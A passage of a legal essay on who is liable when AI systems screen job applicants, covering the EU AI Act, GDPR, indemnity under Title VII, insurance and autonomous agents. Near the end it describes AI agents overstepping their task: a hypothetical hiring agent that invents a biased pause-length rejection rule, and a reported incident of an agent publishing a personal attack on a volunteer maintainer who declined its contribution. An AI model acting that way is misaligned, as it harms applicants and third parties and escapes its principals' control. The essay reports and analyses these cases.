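Uber lost largely because it had to prove that its human review was real, and it was the party that held the evidence. Mobley has to prove that human review was not real at hundreds of employers that are not parties to his case. An employer with Uber's burden of proof would struggle to show real review of applications that no recruiter opened. Putting the burden on the employer works less well when recruiters read every file and have the authority to disagree but still follow the score, as many participants did in the experiments on human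 reviewers.

The Platform Work Directive of 2024 addresses Uber's situation more directly. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write it into national law. The directive covers systems that "take or support" decisions about platform workers, so a platform cannot avoid it by calling its software advisory. A human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, and the platform must give written reasons. If the worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply. The platform must also train and authorise its reviewers to overrule the software, and protect them from punishment for doing so. These duties fall on the labour platform, not on a vendor that supplies its software, and they do not extend to ordinary employers.

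### Hiring and credit as high-risk uses

Under the AI Act, any AI system intended for recruiting or selecting people is high-risk, including one that filters applications or evaluates candidates. Systems that assess people's creditworthiness are also high-risk, unless they are used to detect fraud. The Act does not list tenant screening by name, but a tenant score that measures creditworthiness could qualify, and the Act's preamble mentions that credit scores control access to housing.

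Software that automatically executes rules written by people is generally not AI under the Act. The Act therefore does not cover an employer's instruction to reject anyone without a license, and neither does Lin's theory of agency.

Article 6(3) also exempts some AI tools on the high-risk list if they pose no significant risk, which includes not materially influencing decisions. A tool must meet at least one of four conditions:

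- It performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing a person's assessment.
- It only prepares for an assessment, for example by translating an application.

This exemption sounds like the assistive defence, but it excludes most scoring tools because a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. The GDPR defines profiling as using personal data automatically to evaluate aspects of a person, such as performance at work. Workday could argue that Candidate Skills Match only compares two documents and doesn't evaluate anyone, but that argument is weak because the rating is useful to a recruiter only as an assessment of the applicant. Software that only copies dates and job titles from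 a résumé into a form has a much better claim to the exemption.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also interpret the exemption narrowly. Angene (2026) explains in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* that a hiring tool may be high-risk if it materially influences the decision, even when a human has the final say. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, a provider cannot claim the exemption based solely on human oversight, since oversight does not change what the system is for. A vendor cannot easily qualify by dividing a product into harmless parts either. The law firm Cuatrecasas notes that the exemption does not apply if the parts jointly produce outputs that materially influence a decision about someone.

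The vendor initially judges for itself whether its product is exempt, which another law firm, Freshfields, describes as a self-declaration. New York City employers likewise decide for themselves whether their tools are exempt. Unlike those employers, a vendor relying on Article 6(3) must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, so regulators at least know which claims to check.

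### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The AI Act makes human oversight a duty shared by the provider and the deployer, whereas vendors in the US cases cite it as a reason why they should not be liable. Under Article 14, the provider must design a high-risk system so that people can understand its limits, interpret its output and override it. The design must also help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Under Article 26, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must also tell applicants that it is using such a system to make or help make decisions about them.

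A vendor that hides the reasons for a score might therefore break Article 14, even if every recruiter is free to ignore the score. An employer might break Article 26 by giving a recruiter one afternoon to review 5,000 files, even if the vendor's design is excellent.

Article 86 gives applicants a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the deployer acted on the system's output and the result significantly affected the applicant in a way she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The decision need not be solely automated, so she can ask for an explanation even if a recruiter considered her application carefully. Only the deployer owes her that explanation, and the right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

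### Dates after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act's high-risk duties for hiring and credit were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, which took effect on 27 July, moved them to 2 December 2027, as the National Law Review reports. The European Union said it delayed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The delay covers the definition of a high-risk system and most duties attached to it.

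Article 86 is in a different part of the Act, and the Omnibus did not postpone it. Formally, applicants have had the right to an explanation since August 2026. But the right concerns only high-risk systems, and the article that defines them does not apply until December 2027. An employer can plausibly argue that the right covers no systems before then.

Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. Under the amended Article 111, the Act applies to a high-risk system already on the market only if its design changes significantly after the deadline. According to the regulation's preamble, the date that counts is when the first unit went on the market. A vendor that releases a résumé scorer in November 2027 and leaves its design unchanged could therefore still sell it to new private employers in 2030 without meeting the high-risk rules. That gives vendors a reason to release products early,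 and it will probably lead to disputes over whether retraining a model changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

One change, which took effect immediately, lets vendors and deployers use sensitive data, such as race or health, when strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They may not pass these data to anyone else, which complicates testing if the vendor has the scores and the employer knows the applicants' ethnicity. Age is not sensitive data under the GDPR, so companies never needed this permission to test for the age bias at issue in Mobley's collective action.

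### The proposal to rewrite Article 22

In a separate part of the Omnibus package, the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to amend the GDPR so that companies could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This would weaken a job applicant's best argument against an employer that claims it had to automate. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, objected that the proposal would turn Article 22 from a prohibition with limited exceptions into something weaker.

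Member states were less enthusiastic. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where their governments negotiate, appeared to have removed the changes to the structure of Article 22. The Council agreed its position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that this position would expressly allow companies to develop AI with personal data on the basis of a "legitimate interest", without consent. That would benefit a vendor that trains models on old applications. *Daten-Omnibus* also reports that Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027. For now, Article 22 and the *SCHUFA* judgment remain in force unchanged.

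### Who compensates the applicant

Regulators can fine companies for violating the AI Act, but the Act gives a rejected applicant no claim for damages. Under Article 82 of the GDPR, she can recover for financial loss and for harms such as distress. If a controller and a processor are both responsible, she can recover the full amount from either. She has to prove actual damage, and it must result from a breach of data-protection rules. A processor is liable only if it broke duties specific to processors or departed from the controller's lawful instructions. If an employer instructs its vendor to run a biased model, she could therefore have no GDPR claim against the vendor.

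She would base a discrimination claim on national laws that implement the EU's equality directives. Indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact, occurs when a neutral criterion puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage and the company cannot justify it as an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim. The directives expressly cover selection criteria and access to employment, so job applicants do not face the problem that defeated the plaintiff in *Kleber*. Outside work, the race directive covers housing and other services available to the public, but the age directive applies only to employment and training, so an older borrower would need a national law that goes further than the directive.

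Secrecy can also count against the employer. If an applicant establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove that there was none. In *Danfoss* (1989), the Court of Justice held that an employer with an opaque pay system had to justify it once a woman showed that women earned less on average. In *Meister* (2012), an employer had twice rejected a software developer without an interview and refused to say why or whom it had hired. The Court held that she had no right to that information, but that a complete refusal to disclose anything could help establish a presumption of discrimination. A European applicant may therefore need less evidence to make an employer justify its decision than Mobley will need at trial.

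This helps her mainly against the employer. The directives largely let national law determine who pays, and Germany's Federal Labour Court ruled in January 2014 that a rejected applicant could claim statutory compensation only from the employer, not from the recruitment firm it had used. A software vendor is even further from the employment relationship. A German applicant with the same facts as Mobley, who can test his theory against Workday alone, would probably have to sue each employer.

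In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make claims against AI companies easier to prove. The directive would have let courts order vendors and deployers to disclose evidence about high-risk systems, and in some cases presume that a company's fault had caused the AI's output. Claimants would still have had to establish fault and find a basis for the claim in national law. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement.

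The new Product Liability Directive has become law and covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product and makes the manufacturer liable for defects without proof of fault. But it compensates only for death and injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that is not used professionally. Its preamble states that pure economic loss, privacy violations and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. A person who loses a €60,000 job because of a defective score therefore has no claim under the directive for that loss alone. She might recover for a medically recognized psychological injury if she could show that the software lacked the safety people are entitled to expect and that this caused the injury. An employer that has compensated her for discrimination cannot use the directive to recover its own loss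 from the vendor, because only natural persons are entitled to compensation under it. The employer will usually have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

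## Contracts, indemnity and who bears the cost

Vendors and deployers in the United States also use contracts to divide the cost of a discrimination claim. But federal courts often refuse to enforce the most important clause, the indemnity clause, in which one company promises to reimburse the other. An employer may then have to pay for a flaw in software it could not inspect. If applicants sue only the vendor, as Mobley sued Workday, the vendor may have to pay for its customers' choices as well as its own.

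### Two companies, one rejection

A vendor's liability as an agent does not release the employer, so both companies may have to answer for the same rejection.

The EEOC has brought two such lawsuits over jobs at TCI of Alabama, a recycling company that filled laborer jobs through staffing agencies. In January 2025, it sued TCI for allegedly telling the agencies not to refer women, partly because women would "distract" male workers. "Employers cannot evade Title VII by outsourcing their hiring," the EEOC said of that case. In September 2025, it sued one of the agencies, WorkSmart, for failing to hire or refer women to TCI, according to Bloomberg Law's *EEOC Sues Staffing Company in Alabama for Sex-Based Hiring Bias* (2025). TCI settled for $2.6 million in July 2026, according to Elletson's *Recycling Co. Strikes $2.6M Deal In EEOC Sex Bias Suit* (2026).

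Rejected applicants generally cannot collect the same lost wages twice. If both companies are liable, they are left to argue over who pays.

### Workday's published terms

Workday publishes an End User Subscription Agreement for customers that buy through a reseller. Large customers may negotiate different terms, but the published ones show Workday's opening position in negotiations.

| Subject | What the agreement provides | Effect on a discrimination claim |
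|---|---|---|
| Lawful use | The customer is solely responsible for the "accuracy, quality, and legality" of its content; each company promises to obey the law | The companies may dispute whether a biased rating comes from the customer's content or Workday's model |
| Workday's indemnity | Covers only claims that the service infringes intellectual property | An employer that applicants sue over a rating gets no indemnity |
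| Customer's indemnity | Covers claims arising from the customer's content, among others | Workday could try to make a customer pay if the customer's data caused the bias |
| Liability cap | Fees for the previous 12 months, except for Workday's indemnity and for gross negligence, willful misconduct or fraud | Limits what an employer can recover for breach of contract |
| Use of data | Workday may use the customer's content "only to provide the Service" | May restrict testing across customers |

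An earlier version, Workday's *Master Subscription Agreement*, also forbade customers to use the service in violation of applicable laws.

Workday's *The Universal Framework*, a guide to its standard contract, describes similar limits for direct customers. It also lists four costs of a data breach that Workday will pay without a cap, including notifying the people affected and monitoring their credit. Workday makes no such promise about compensating rejected applicants. It offers audit reports on security, privacy and operations. Customers can pay to join an audit program, but the guide describes it in the same terms and does not mention tests for bias.

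The guide also says that customers cannot end a multi-year contract early just because they want to. That limits one of the powers on which Chang bases the employer's control.

### What a disclaimer can do

A vendor can add a clause stating that the customer makes every employment decision and that the vendor is not the customer's agent. CoreLogic's contract included the second statement. Under § 1.02 of the Restatement, that label does not determine whether the vendor is an agent, but the clause may be useful evidence if it matches what happens in practice, for example if the contract requires recruiters to read every file and they do. The clause is weak evidence if nobody opens the files with low scores.

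The clause also cannot take away the applicant's rights, because she never agreed to it. A vendor could ask her to accept its own terms when she creates an account, but the Supreme Court said in *Alexander v. Gardner-Denver* (1974) that people cannot waive their Title VII rights in advance. Such terms might send her claim to private arbitration but would not eliminate it.

### No right to contribution under Title VII

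If the contract doesn't mention discrimination claims, the company that pays has no federal right under Title VII to make the other company share the cost. The U.S. Supreme Court set that rule in *Northwest Airlines, Inc. v. Transport Workers Union of America, AFL-CIO* (1981). From 1947 to 1974, the airline paid its male cabin attendants more than its female ones for work that a court found to be equal. It had set the wages in agreements with unions, in response to their demands. The women sought damages only from the airline. Facing a bill of more than $20 million, it sued two unions for contribution, meaning payment of their share.

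The Supreme Court ruled against the airline without dissent, though it was willing to assume that the unions bore significant responsibility and that contribution would be good policy. The Court saw no sign that Congress meant to give employers a right to contribution, since Congress had directed Title VII and the Equal Pay Act against them. It also thought that judges should not add to remedies Congress had set out so carefully. Most lower courts that had considered the question under Title VII had allowed contribution.

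The ruling could hurt a vendor badly. Under the agent theory, a vendor counts as an "employer", so if Mobley wins his race claim, Workday will be in the airline's position. Even if Workday showed that its customers turned on the features and rejected the applicants, it would have no federal right to make those customers contribute to the damages. Applicants can therefore determine which company bears the loss by choosing whom to sue.

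The vendor could also seek reimbursement under agency law. Under § 8.14 of the Restatement, a principal must generally reimburse its agent for a loss that the principal ought fairly to bear. But that duty does not normally cover losses from the agent's own wrongdoing, and Workday could hardly claim reimbursement as an agent while denying that it is one.

### Promises to reimburse

Contribution divides a loss between wrongdoers, while indemnity moves the whole loss from one to another. *Northwest Airlines* left open whether companies could agree on indemnity by contract, and several trial courts have since held that Title VII bars such agreements.

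In January 2010, in *EEOC v. Blockbuster Inc*, the District of Maryland rejected an indemnity claim by Blockbuster, the video-rental chain, against a staffing company. The EEOC had sued Blockbuster over harassment at a warehouse, and the staffing company had promised to cover such claims. The court held that Title VII could not achieve its purpose if an employer could "contract around its obligations". It also rejected Blockbuster's claim for breach of contract, which it considered equivalent to indemnity. In *Thurmond v. Drive Automotive Industries of America, Inc* (2013), the District of South Carolina followed *Blockbuster*, although each company had promised to indemnify the other only for its own violations. The court distinguished earlier cases in which the plaintiff had sued both companies, so an employer may have a better chance of recovering from a vendor that is also a defendant.

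TCI argued more boldly that if it had told the agencies not to refer women, they had broken the law by obeying and had to reimburse it. In *Equal Employment Opportunity Commission v. TCI of Alabama, LLC* (2026), the Northern District of Alabama dismissed the claim in March, including the part for legal fees, before anyone had decided whether TCI had discriminated. The judge objected that TCI could otherwise tell others to help it violate the law and have them pay "if TCI got caught". He added that the agencies might still be liable in another case.

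These rulings make the most sense when the employer caused the violation or could have stopped it. TCI allegedly ordered the discrimination, and Blockbuster allegedly knew of the harassment. An employer that bought a proprietary model may have had no way to find the flaw, so denying it reimbursement probably would not make it more careful.

Courts have reached similar results under other civil-rights statutes. In *Equal Rights Center v. Niles Bolton Associates* (2010), the Fourth Circuit barred an apartment owner from recovering from its architect for violations of the Fair Housing Act and the Americans with Disabilities Act. The Supreme Court declined to review the decision, according to SCOTUSblog's *Archstone Multifamily Series I Trust v. Niles Bolton Associates, Inc*, but that does not mean it endorsed the ruling. Haynes Boone's *Federal Accessibility Requirements Are Not Delegable* describes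 the ban on indemnity as the prevailing view under these statutes, but notes that courts disagree about contribution.

The Ninth Circuit, the appeals court above Judge Lin, has been more willing to enforce such contracts. In *City of Los Angeles v. AECOM Services, Inc.* (2017), two disabled people had sued the city over an inaccessible bus station, and the city then sued the companies responsible for its design and construction. The court let the city's claims proceed because they covered only losses that the contractors' own actions had caused. It reasoned that cities have to hire others for this work, that the contractor may be best placed to comply, and that barring the claims would weaken the contractor's incentive to comply. But a city could not pass on responsibility for its own policies and oversight.

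By that reasoning, an employer could recover from a vendor if the vendor's model gives older applicants lower scores, but not for a cut-off the employer chose or for its own failure to check the results. *AECOM* concerned public services under the disability statutes, so the Ninth Circuit could still treat Title VII differently. The vendor would cite *Northwest Airlines*, and the employer could answer with the court's statement in *AECOM* that a federal statute does not override a state-law claim merely by failing to provide a similar one.

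Indemnity may not be available for Mobley's age claim. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act uses the remedies of the Fair Labor Standards Act, and courts disagree about whether the latter allows indemnity. The Fourth Circuit barred it in *Lyle v. Food Lion* (1992), but a federal court in Florida allowed joint employers to seek it from each other in *Haynes v. Ocean Hospitalities* (2013).

Suppose an employer pays a vendor $300,000 a year, applicants win $2 million under Title VII, and the two companies are equally at fault. The result depends on whom the applicants sued, what the contract provides and which decision the court follows:

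| Situation | Employer bears | Vendor bears |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants sue the employer; the contract has no relevant clause | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Applicants sue the vendor; the contract has no relevant clause | $0 | $2,000,000 |
| Applicants sue the employer; the vendor promised full indemnity; the court follows *Blockbuster* | $2,000,000 | $0 |
| Applicants sue the employer; the vendor promised to cover its own share; the court follows *AECOM* | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
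| The same, but a 12-month cap applies to the promise | $1,700,000 | $300,000 |

An employer that negotiates a promise to share the cost therefore also needs to exempt that promise from the cap.

### Would liability cripple software vendors?

Chang expects vendors to argue that agent liability would paralyze the subscription software business. Workday bases its prices on factors such as how many employees a customer has, while its possible liability grows with the number of applicants. Without a right to contribution, one judgment could ruin a small vendor. Vendors might also react in ways that hurt applicants. To look more like sellers of ordinary software such as spreadsheets, they could stop advising customers on settings, stop monitoring results and add more disclaimers.

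Chang replies that staffing agencies and recruiters have faced agent liability for decades without collapsing, that companies supplying only a tool would not be agents, and that contracts can divide the remaining risk. The comparison with staffing agencies is reasonable but incomplete, because an agency handles far fewer people than an AI vendor and can look at each of them. The decisions Chang cites to support it concerned bodies such as a pension administrator and a health plan, so they are poor evidence of how staffing agencies coped with liability.

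The argument about contracts is the weakest of the three. Chang says that standard indemnity language "allocates exactly this kind of legal risk", but Workday's published indemnity covers only intellectual property. Chang also does not discuss the rulings against indemnity under Title VII. If other courts follow them, companies will have to allocate the risk mainly through price, with the vendor charging more or the customer demanding a discount.

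Only the vendor can test a model across all its customers, which is a better answer to the objection, since one employer may screen too few people to rule out chance. Workday says all its customers use the same release of its software, which fits the reasoning in *Raines* that such a company is best placed to correct a problem for everyone. An opaque model would also do little to protect a vendor, because an employer that cannot see the criteria can hardly have chosen them.

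But a useful test also requires applicants' ages and recruiters' decisions, which the vendor may lack. It is debatable whether a study of bias across customers falls within Workday's right to use those customers' content "only to provide the Service". A contract could settle that question by expressly permitting such tests, and could require the vendor to share the results.

### When a test becomes evidence

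Vendors, by contrast, worry that testing will create evidence against them. Workday's own bias tests are privileged in *Mobley*, but a test that its lawyers had not directed might not be. Knowing about a disparity can also increase what a vendor owes. Under the age statute, a court doubles back pay if the violation was willful, meaning that the defendant knew its conduct was illegal or recklessly disregarded that possibility. If a vendor found a large disparity and kept selling the same model, its customers could also argue that it had been grossly negligent, which removes the liability cap in Workday's agreement.

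The vendor most at risk is one that tests its model, finds a problem and does nothing about it. A vendor that avoids testing is also at risk, because a court could treat deliberate ignorance as reckless, and California's regulations make a lack of testing relevant evidence.

### Insurance

Employers' employment practices insurance typically covers discrimination claims by job applicants. It may not cover a vendor, because the people suing the vendor applied for jobs with its customers. The vendor's professional liability policy covers mistakes in its services but may exclude discrimination. A vendor with both policies could have no cover for a claim like Mobley's. Many states forbid insurance for deliberate wrongs, so disparate impact is usually easier to insure than intentional discrimination.

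Some insurers are now excluding AI as well. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These exclusions should have little effect on hiring claims, because general liability policies commonly exclude employment discrimination already and many scoring models are not generative. The insurer W. R. Berkley has drafted a much broader exclusion for professional liability and some other policies, which applies to almost any use of AI. A vendor with this exclusion in its policy would probably have to pay for a biased résumé score itself. An employer relying on a small vendor's promise to share the cost should also check the vendor's insurance, because a vendor without cover may be unable to pay.

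## What the doctrine means for autonomous AI agents

The software in *Mobley* mostly rates people who have already applied. An AI agent can also search for candidates, write to them, interview them and send rejections without a person approving each step. If it does something nobody asked for, the people it harms still need a person or company to sue, because a program has no legal capacity.

### Why the program is not the agent

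Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, a program cannot be an agent because § 1.04 reserves that role for a "person", meaning an individual, organization or other entity that can hold rights and owe obligations. Comment e to § 1.04 treats a program as an instrument of whoever uses it. DeMott, the reporter responsible for drafting the Restatement, compares a program to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine in *Agency Law in Cyberspace*.

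A program's malfunction therefore leaves its user in the same legal position as any other machine failure would, even if neither the user nor the designer expected it. An employer is not vicariously liable for a tort that an employee commits on a "frolic," an excursion for the employee's own purposes. DeMott denies that a malfunctioning program resembles such an employee, so a company cannot escape responsibility by arguing that its software was on a frolic.

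The typewriter comparison fits an AI agent less well than it fitted the programs of 2006, because an AI agent can select who receives its messages. The comment describes the law "at present", which leaves courts room to change it.

Judge Lin's phrase "an automated agent" did not change the rule that software cannot be a legal agent, since the agent she identified was Workday itself. Chang's essay also analyzes the vendor, but its last line, "The algorithm was always the agent", conflicts with the Restatement it relies on.

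### The program as the deployer's instrument

The best-known application of the instrument rule comes from Canada. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and claim the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page with Air Canada's policy, which did not allow claims after travel. The airline refused to pay.

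In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal understood this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called the argument "a remarkable submission". It considered the airline responsible for all the information on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or the chatbot.

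The tribunal decides small claims, and its rulings do not bind other courts. Moffatt also sued only the deployer, so the tribunal had no reason to consider whether a chatbot's supplier might be liable too.

US contract law reaches a similar result by statute. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, which every state except New York has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to initiate an action or respond "without review or action by an individual." The official commentary calls an electronic agent a tool of its user, and despite the name it is not an agent in the common-law sense. Under § 14, two such programs can form a binding contract even if no individual knew of the terms. The drafters foresaw that programs might one day act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to adapt the definition.

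Suppose an employer tells its AI agent to offer no more than $25 an hour, but the agent offers a candidate $30 and she accepts. The limit may not protect the employer if she didn't know about it. DeMott describes *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.* (1917), in which a record company had authorized its representative to promise singers payment only out of a recital's revenue. He hired them on the usual unconditional terms, and the company had to honor those terms because the singers had no reason to suspect such an unusual restriction. However, the candidate must reasonably believe that the agent has authority to make the offer, and the employer must have done something to cause that belief. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express* (2006), a man used a company's e-mail domain to order railcars worth more than $115,000. The court held that the address alone did not make it reasonable to think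 he could bind the company. An offer for a job on the employer's own careers page, after interviews the employer arranged, is much stronger evidence of authority than an e-mail address.

These rules determine who is bound by a contract, but not who is liable for an unlawful rejection. California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, covers a broader range of lawsuits and bars a defendant that "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI autonomously caused the plaintiff's harm. The defendant can still contest causation and foreseeability, or argue that someone else was at fault. Like Connecticut's bar on blaming the software, AB 316 removes one defence without creating new liability. As a state statute, it cannot remove a defence to a federal claim.

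### Amazon v. Perplexity

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider who acts when an AI agent uses a website. Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional AI agent, the Assistant. Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes how it shops on Amazon:

1. The user asks the Assistant to find a product, and the browser on the user's computer loads Amazon's page.
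2. The Assistant takes screenshots and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers reply with instructions for navigating the page, and the Assistant carries them out in the browser.

Amazon tried to block the Assistant, demanded that Perplexity stop, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. In March 2026 a trial judge granted a preliminary injunction. She found that Amazon would probably succeed even though users had permitted the Assistant to enter their accounts, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law by Accessing Amazon* (2026).

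The Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction on 4 August. It held that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers, because Perplexity's servers never communicated with them directly. The court said the Assistant had not accessed them on Perplexity's behalf either, because it was "a tool, not a person", and the user had gained access with its help. The full court declined to rehear the case on 10 September, according to Everything-PR's *Ninth Circuit Sides With Perplexity Over Amazon* (2026).

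This ruling is a weak analogy for Workday's case, though Workday could cite it to argue that its customers reject applicants and its software merely helps them. Liability under the anti-hacking statute depends on who gained access to a computer, whereas Title VII covers "any agent" of an employer, so the vendor and the customer can both be liable. The Ninth Circuit also read the anti-hacking law narrowly because the same words define a crime, while courts read Title VII broadly because it is a remedial statute. Finally, Comet runs on the user's own computer, while Workday hosts the platform its customers use.

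The court disclaimed any "new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left tort claims open. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) reports that the court also noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. A user's permission therefore does not protect an AI agent from every objection by the website. The same would be true if an employer sent an AI agent to collect profiles from a networking site that forbids automated access.

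The ruling's reliance on technical design could produce odd results. Wilson Sonsini advises companies that operate AI agents to avoid connecting their servers directly to other companies' websites. If they follow that advice, responsibility for the same purchase could depend on which computer sent the request. In comments published with McCarthy's article, law professor Eric Goldman says he expects courts to examine how much a provider helps its users. He suggests that the provider becomes the legally relevant actor at some "undefined and currently invisible line". A software trade group that supported Amazon complained of "profound uncertainty" about when an operator is responsible for its AI agent, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

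Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that the complaint accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. Different facts could matter a great deal, since the Ninth Circuit limited its holding to the record before it.

In May 2025, a Georgia court also ruled for an AI company. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, ChatGPT gave a journalist false statements about a man named Walters, which the journalist recognized as false within about 90 minutes. The court rejected Walters's defamation claim. Chang uses the case to show where vendor liability ends, because the journalist chose the question and judged the answer, whereas an employer that lets software reject people has delegated the judgment. The distinction is sensible, but it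 is Chang's own, since the case was about defamation and not agency.

### An AI agent invents a criterion

Suppose a hospital needs ten receptionists. It asks a vendor's AI agent to find candidates who have two years' experience and can work weekends. The vendor built the AI agent on a language model that it rents from a model developer. The AI agent searches networking sites and the hospital's old applications, invites 600 people to interview, and interviews the 400 who accept. It rejects 370 of them and sends the other 30 to a recruiter.

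During the interviews, the AI agent starts rejecting anyone who takes more than three seconds, on average, to begin answering, although nobody asked it to. Of the 400 people interviewed, 150 are over forty. The rule eliminates 90 of them (60 percent) but only 75 of the other 250 (30 percent). It also eliminates people who stammer.

| Company | What it chose | What it could change | What it normally sees |
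|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital | The job requirements, and to use the AI agent | Its instructions, and individual rejections | The 30 recommended candidates |
| Vendor | The AI agent's standing instructions, tools and data sources | The product, for every customer | Interview logs, if it keeps and reads them |
| Model developer | The model's training | The model, for every vendor | Requests to the model, but not the whole hiring process |

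The hospital is the easiest of the three to hold responsible because it is the employer, it acted on the results, and the program was its instrument. It could still defend the pause rule, but it would struggle to show that a three-second pause matters at a reception desk, and it cannot say it chose the rule for a reason.

Under Lin's delegation test, the vendor is probably an agent because the hospital delegated the rejection of candidates to it. The vendor cannot claim that the pause rule was the hospital's own criterion. The vendor may also be an employment agency. Lin dismissed that theory in *Mobley* because Mobley had found the jobs himself, but this AI agent finds candidates for the hospital. The theory may not help the older candidates much, though. Workday argued that the statutes do not allow disparate-impact claims against employment agencies, and the court did not decide the question.

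The vendor might reply that it was not the hospital's agent for an act the hospital never authorized. Under § 2.01 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent has actual authority if it "reasonably believes", based on what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it to act that way. This definition is hard to apply here because the AI agent is not a person, so its "belief" does not count, and nobody at the vendor knew the pause rule existed or had any belief about it.

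A court could ask instead what the vendor reasonably understood its job to be. If the hospital hired the vendor to assess candidates, choosing how to assess them was part of that job, and an agent that does an authorized task badly is still acting within the scope of its authority. This is the better reading, because otherwise a vendor could more easily deny being an agent by supervising its product less.

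The words "any agent" could cover the model developer if it were the vendor's subagent. Under § 3.15 of the Restatement, a subagent is a person whom an agent appoints to perform functions that the agent has agreed to perform for its principal. A subagent is also an agent of the original principal, so the developer would be the hospital's agent too.

But the developer looks more like the maker of Lin's spreadsheet. It agreed to supply a general-purpose model, not to choose receptionists, and it may never have heard of the hospital. It has a contract with the vendor and runs the model on its own servers, unlike someone who publishes a model for anyone to download, but neither fact shows that it consented to act for the hospital. The answer could change if the developer sold a special version for interviewing job candidates, or if its staff helped the vendor write the assessment. The vendor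 would also need the hospital's permission, express or implied, to appoint a subagent.

Programmers call a program a "subagent" when an AI agent assigns it part of a task. The program is not a subagent in law, for the same reason that the AI agent is not a legal agent.

Responsibility is least clear where the three companies' choices combine. The model may have learned from its training data to associate hesitation with weak answers. The vendor may have asked for "confident communicators" in its instructions, and the hospital may have added that reception is busy. All three companies would then have contributed to the pause rule, though none of them chose it. An applicant suing the hospital or the vendor can argue that the defendant used the rule, wherever it came from. But she first has to discover that the rule exists, and the AI agent may write only that she was "not the strongest fit".

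### Less assistance, less control

An AI agent's autonomy weakens the defence that it only assists human decision-makers. The hospital did not select the criterion, and although recruiters used their own judgment on the last 30 applicants, none of them considered the 370 whom the agent rejected.

The same facts make control harder to prove, because the hospital can hardly correct a rule it does not know about. If each interview lasted 20 minutes, listening to all 400 would take about 133 hours. A recruiter who heard only the 30 successful interviews would spend ten hours and might not notice the rule, because everyone in them answered promptly.

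In another respect, an AI agent is easier to control than a model that scores résumés. An employer usually cannot tell a scoring model to ignore employment gaps, but it may be able to tell an AI agent, in plain English and halfway through the job, to ignore pauses. That looks like the right to give "interim instructions" that Chang relies on, and the hospital would keep that right even if it never used it.

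The vendor can object that an instruction to a program is not an instruction to the company that made it. Similarly, a customer who selects a wash at a self-service car wash does not become the owner's principal. The objection is weaker if the vendor runs the AI agent continuously and has promised that it will follow the employer's directions, because the vendor then provides its service by making the agent follow those directions.

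A vendor could require a recruiter to approve each rejection. If recruiters considered each one, their review would strengthen both the evidence of control and the assistive defence. If they approved 370 rejections with one click, the approval would show that the hospital could have intervened but left the decisions to the software.

### When an AI agent attacked a volunteer

An incident in February 2026 shows how an AI agent can exceed its task and harm an outsider. An agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a change to Matplotlib, free software for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain the project, declined it under a policy on AI-written contributions. The agent then published a blog post attacking him by name and accusing him of prejudice. Shambaugh described the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026). The agent's operator later came forward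 anonymously and denied ordering the post or reading it before publication.

If that account is true, the operator wanted the AI agent to contribute to software, but it also published a personal attack. Under the Restatement's approach, the AI agent was still the operator's instrument, and the operator could not call the post a frolic. The operator would not necessarily be liable for defamation, however, because defamation generally requires fault, such as carelessness about whether a statement is true. Someone who never saw the post might be careless in leaving the AI agent unsupervised, yet have no view about what the post said. Shambaugh also could not tell at first whom to hold responsible. A rejected job applicant normally knows the employer's name but may not know who supplied the AI agent.

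### Judging AI agents by objective standards

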